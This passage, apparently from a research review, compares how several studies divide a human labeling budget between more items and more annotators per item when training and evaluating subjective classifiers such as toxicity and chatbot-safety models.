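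In the sentiment task, about 57% of the labels that were unexpected given the model's predictions differed from the dataset's final label. In a value-laden task, some unexpected labels would be honest dissent, and two more annotators would usually outvote the dissenter. The method therefore suits a developer who wants the majority label, but it could do harm if the goal is to capture the spread of views.

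### Testing two models against each other

Test labels serve a different purpose, showing which of two models is better. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) built a simulator to find out how to divide a test budget. The forest in the title is many items with few annotators each, and the tree is a few items with many annotators each.

For each item, the simulator sets the probability that a person would choose each label, based on the disagreement in a real dataset. It draws K human labels from these probabilities, and K answers from a model A that follows the same probabilities and so reflects human opinion perfectly. A second model, B, is worse by design:

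B's probabilities = (1 − ε) × human probabilities + ε × random noise

The researchers then checked whether a significance test could detect that A was better. They tried budgets of 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 annotators per item. (Google's blog post about the work gives the first range as the number of items, but in the paper it is the total number of labels.) The datasets covered toxic comments, chatbot safety (DICES), offensive posts judged by people in 21 countries (D3code) and tweets about jobs.

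They scored the models with several metrics, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy measures how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human label. Total variation adds up the differences between the human and model shares for each label. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model gives 80%, the model's score on that comment is |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.4, and lower is better. The table gives the smallest budget that was enough at ε = 0.3 and the best number of annotators per item at that budget.

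| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

More annotators can make accuracy less useful for comparing models. Suppose that 70% of people call a comment toxic, and that model A says "toxic" 70% of the time and model B 60%. With one answer from each model, A matches a randomly chosen person 58% of the time and B 54%. With hundreds of answers from people and from each model, the majority answer is "toxic" in every case, so both models count as correct and accuracy no longer distinguishes them.

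Total variation has the opposite problem. With one label per item, the human share is always 0% or 100%, so a comment that divides people looks unanimous.

In the Google post *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few. They write that developers often need more than 10, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough if the split between items and annotators per item suits the measure. An earlier paper, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more repeatable at a fixed budget.

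I would treat the largest numbers of annotators per item with some skepticism. With 120 annotators per comment, 1,000 labels cover only eight comments. Eight can be enough in the simulator because it adds noise to model B on every item. A real classifier might do well on most comments but fail on those in African American English, and a test of eight comments could easily include none of those. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or check their results by collecting new data.

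With the same budget of 1,000 labels, their confidence interval for total variation on toxic comments was narrowest with five annotators per comment. The case for more than 10 annotators therefore depends partly on which statistical method the developer uses.

### The same annotators on many items

The simulator treated all labels as independent, but in practice one person labels many items, and a strict annotator is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real annotators along with their labels.

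In the toxicity dataset, the same few people labeled all 20 comments in a batch. When the researchers kept the batches together, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 labels to 2,500. For a measure of the spread of opinion, the budget rose from 500 labels to 1,000, and the best number of annotators per comment rose from 9 to 20. Budgets that ignore the shared annotators within batches are therefore likely to be too small.

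The new results also conflict with the advice to use one annotator per item when measuring accuracy. One was still best for toxic comments, but 40 were best for DICES and 100 for D3code, at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000 labels. The conflict may arise because the two papers make the weaker model worse in different ways, but neither paper tests this.

Researchers who rank systems by average score have a stronger case for more items. Suppose that quality varies between items with variance v₁, and that annotators' scores for the same item vary with variance v₂. If B independent labels are divided among items with K annotators each, the variance of the average score is

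(K × v₁ + v₂) / B

This is smallest when K is 1. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) also recommend one annotator per item, based on real data, in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Professional translators marked errors in the output of translation systems, and the researchers simulated repeated studies to see which design gave the same ranking each time. They warn that tasks with more disagreement may need a different design. They also strongly recommend having the same person judge every system's version of a text, so that a strict annotator doesn't penalize only one system.

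*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt's result that, under certain assumptions about comparing two yes-or-no classifiers, a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on relabeling old ones.

### When extra annotators stop helping

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied training models to predict the spread of opinion. The study used ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained models on soft labels made from the judgments of 3 to 100 of those annotators, using the same 2,179 sentence pairs each time, and repeated the experiment with DICES.

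Kohli measured how closely a model's probabilities matched the share of annotators who chose each label, and how well its uncertainty identified the items on which annotators disagreed. The table shows how much of the full improvement over majority labels each number of annotators achieved, where the full improvement came from 100 annotators for the sentence pairs and 58 for DICES.

| Annotators per item | Sentence pairs: matching shares | Sentence pairs: finding contested items | DICES: matching shares | DICES: finding contested items |
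|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Ten annotators per item were nearly enough to match the shares, which depends mostly on the size of the largest group. Finding contested items, which depends more on the size of the minority, took 20 to 50 annotators per item.

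Moving a fixed portion of each label's probability to the other answers requires no extra annotation, but in Kohli's test it gave only part of the benefit of real soft labels. The model's probabilities matched the human shares better, but the model became no better at finding contested items. The correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement was at most 0.49, compared with 0.64 for real soft labels, so a model evidently needs training labels that show which items divide people.

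Because Kohli kept the items fixed, 10 annotators per item cost ten times as much as one. The experiment shows how much the extra labels add, but not whether spending the same money on new items would have helped more.

### Spreading labels thinly

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, held the budget fixed. They used conversations in which three annotators had labeled the emotion of each turn. Their model was given some of the labels for one turn and predicted how all three annotators would label the next. The researchers either spread the available labels evenly over the turns or put three on some turns and none on the rest.

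Spreading labels across more turns did better in all 15 combinations of three datasets and five budgets, significantly so in 14. With a budget averaging one label per turn, it raised the typical probability the model gave to the annotators' actual labels by 4% to 41%, depending on the dataset. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues predicted one annotator's label from the others' labels for the same turn. The second label improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first.

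This doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to use more than 10 annotators per item, even though both studies are about the spread of opinion. The emotion model had to make a prediction after every turn, including those without labels, so leaving turns unlabeled was a disadvantage that a test set avoids by leaving unlabeled items out. The emotion data also had only three annotators per turn, so the study didn't test whether 20 are better than 10.

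Training and testing also use labels differently. If 100 similar comments get one label each and 60 of those labels are "toxic", a model can learn to give such comments a probability of about 0.6. A test that compares the model's probability with the share of annotators who called each comment toxic can't pool labels across comments in this way. So it is reasonable to collect few labels per item for training and more for testing, but none of these studies tests that combination on a value-laden task.

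### Choosing who labels each item

Active learning, the method Google used to pick ads, normally chooses only which items to label. In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024), van der Meer, Falk and colleagues also chose who would label them. In each round, their software picked a batch of items and then one annotator for each item. One strategy was to pick the person who had most often used the label that was rarest so far. Another was to pick the person whose earlier items were least like the new one, and a third was to pick the person whose labeling was least like that of the other available annotators.

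On DICES, where each conversation had about 73 labels, the approach used up to 38% fewer labels than training on the full dataset. The best strategy also had a higher F1 against majority labels than full training (63.1 compared with 59.0). Ordinary active learning, which used every available label for each item it chose, needed almost as many labels as full training.

Picking annotators at random also saved 37%, so most of the saving came from buying labels one at a time. The choice of annotator seemed to matter more for F1, which was only 53.2 with random annotators. But the test set had only about 99 conversations, and the scores are averages of three runs, so part of the F1 gap could be chance.

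The third strategy, which looked for unusual annotators, gave the best results for the 10% of annotators whose labels the model predicted worst. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, their average error fell to 0.370, compared with 0.453 when the software picked annotators at random. But the error against the overall spread of opinion rose from 0.100 to 0.142. Late in training, the collected labels showed about the right amount of disagreement on only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% for random choice, because the strategy had collected so much dissent that it exaggerated how divided people were.

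On two other datasets, which had three or four labels per item, choosing annotators had a negligible advantage over ordinary active learning. The experiments were also simulations that used labels people had already given. A real project would have to reach the chosen annotators and persuade them to do the work.

### An illustration with 3,000 labels

All these comparisons assume that annotators work separately and that every label costs the same. Neither assumption holds when experts agree on labels through discussion. At the crowd prices given earlier, the budget for 3,000 single labels would pay for two people to discuss only 125 items, and experts would cost more. The results above therefore don't show whether discussed expert labels are worth their price.

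Suppose a developer has a budget of 3,000 ordinary crowd labels for a toxicity classifier, with 1,800 for training and 1,200 for testing. The split below is only an illustration, and no study has tested it.

| | Target: majority label | Target: spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 1,800 labels | 1,500 comments labeled once, then two more labels for the 150 most surprising | 600 comments with three annotators each, kept as soft labels |
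| Testing, 1,200 labels | 1,200 comments with one annotator each | 60 comments with 20 annotators each |

When the target is the majority label, testing a classifier on 1,200 comments with one label each measures an accuracy of about 80% to within 2.3 percentage points. With 60 comments, the margin would be about 10 points. The classifier will score lower against single labels than against the true majority, but the better of two classifiers should still score higher if annotators disagree with the majority at random.

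Twenty annotators per comment give a rough picture of the spread of opinion. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, the share among 20 annotators will usually be between 40% and 80%. A group that makes up 13% of the annotators would supply two or three of the 20 labels on a typical comment, too few to estimate the group's view of that comment. Over all 60 comments, the group would supply about 156 labels, enough for a rough comparison with everyone else. A developer who needs the group's view of each comment would have to recruit its members specifically, which would leave fewer labels for other people or other comments.
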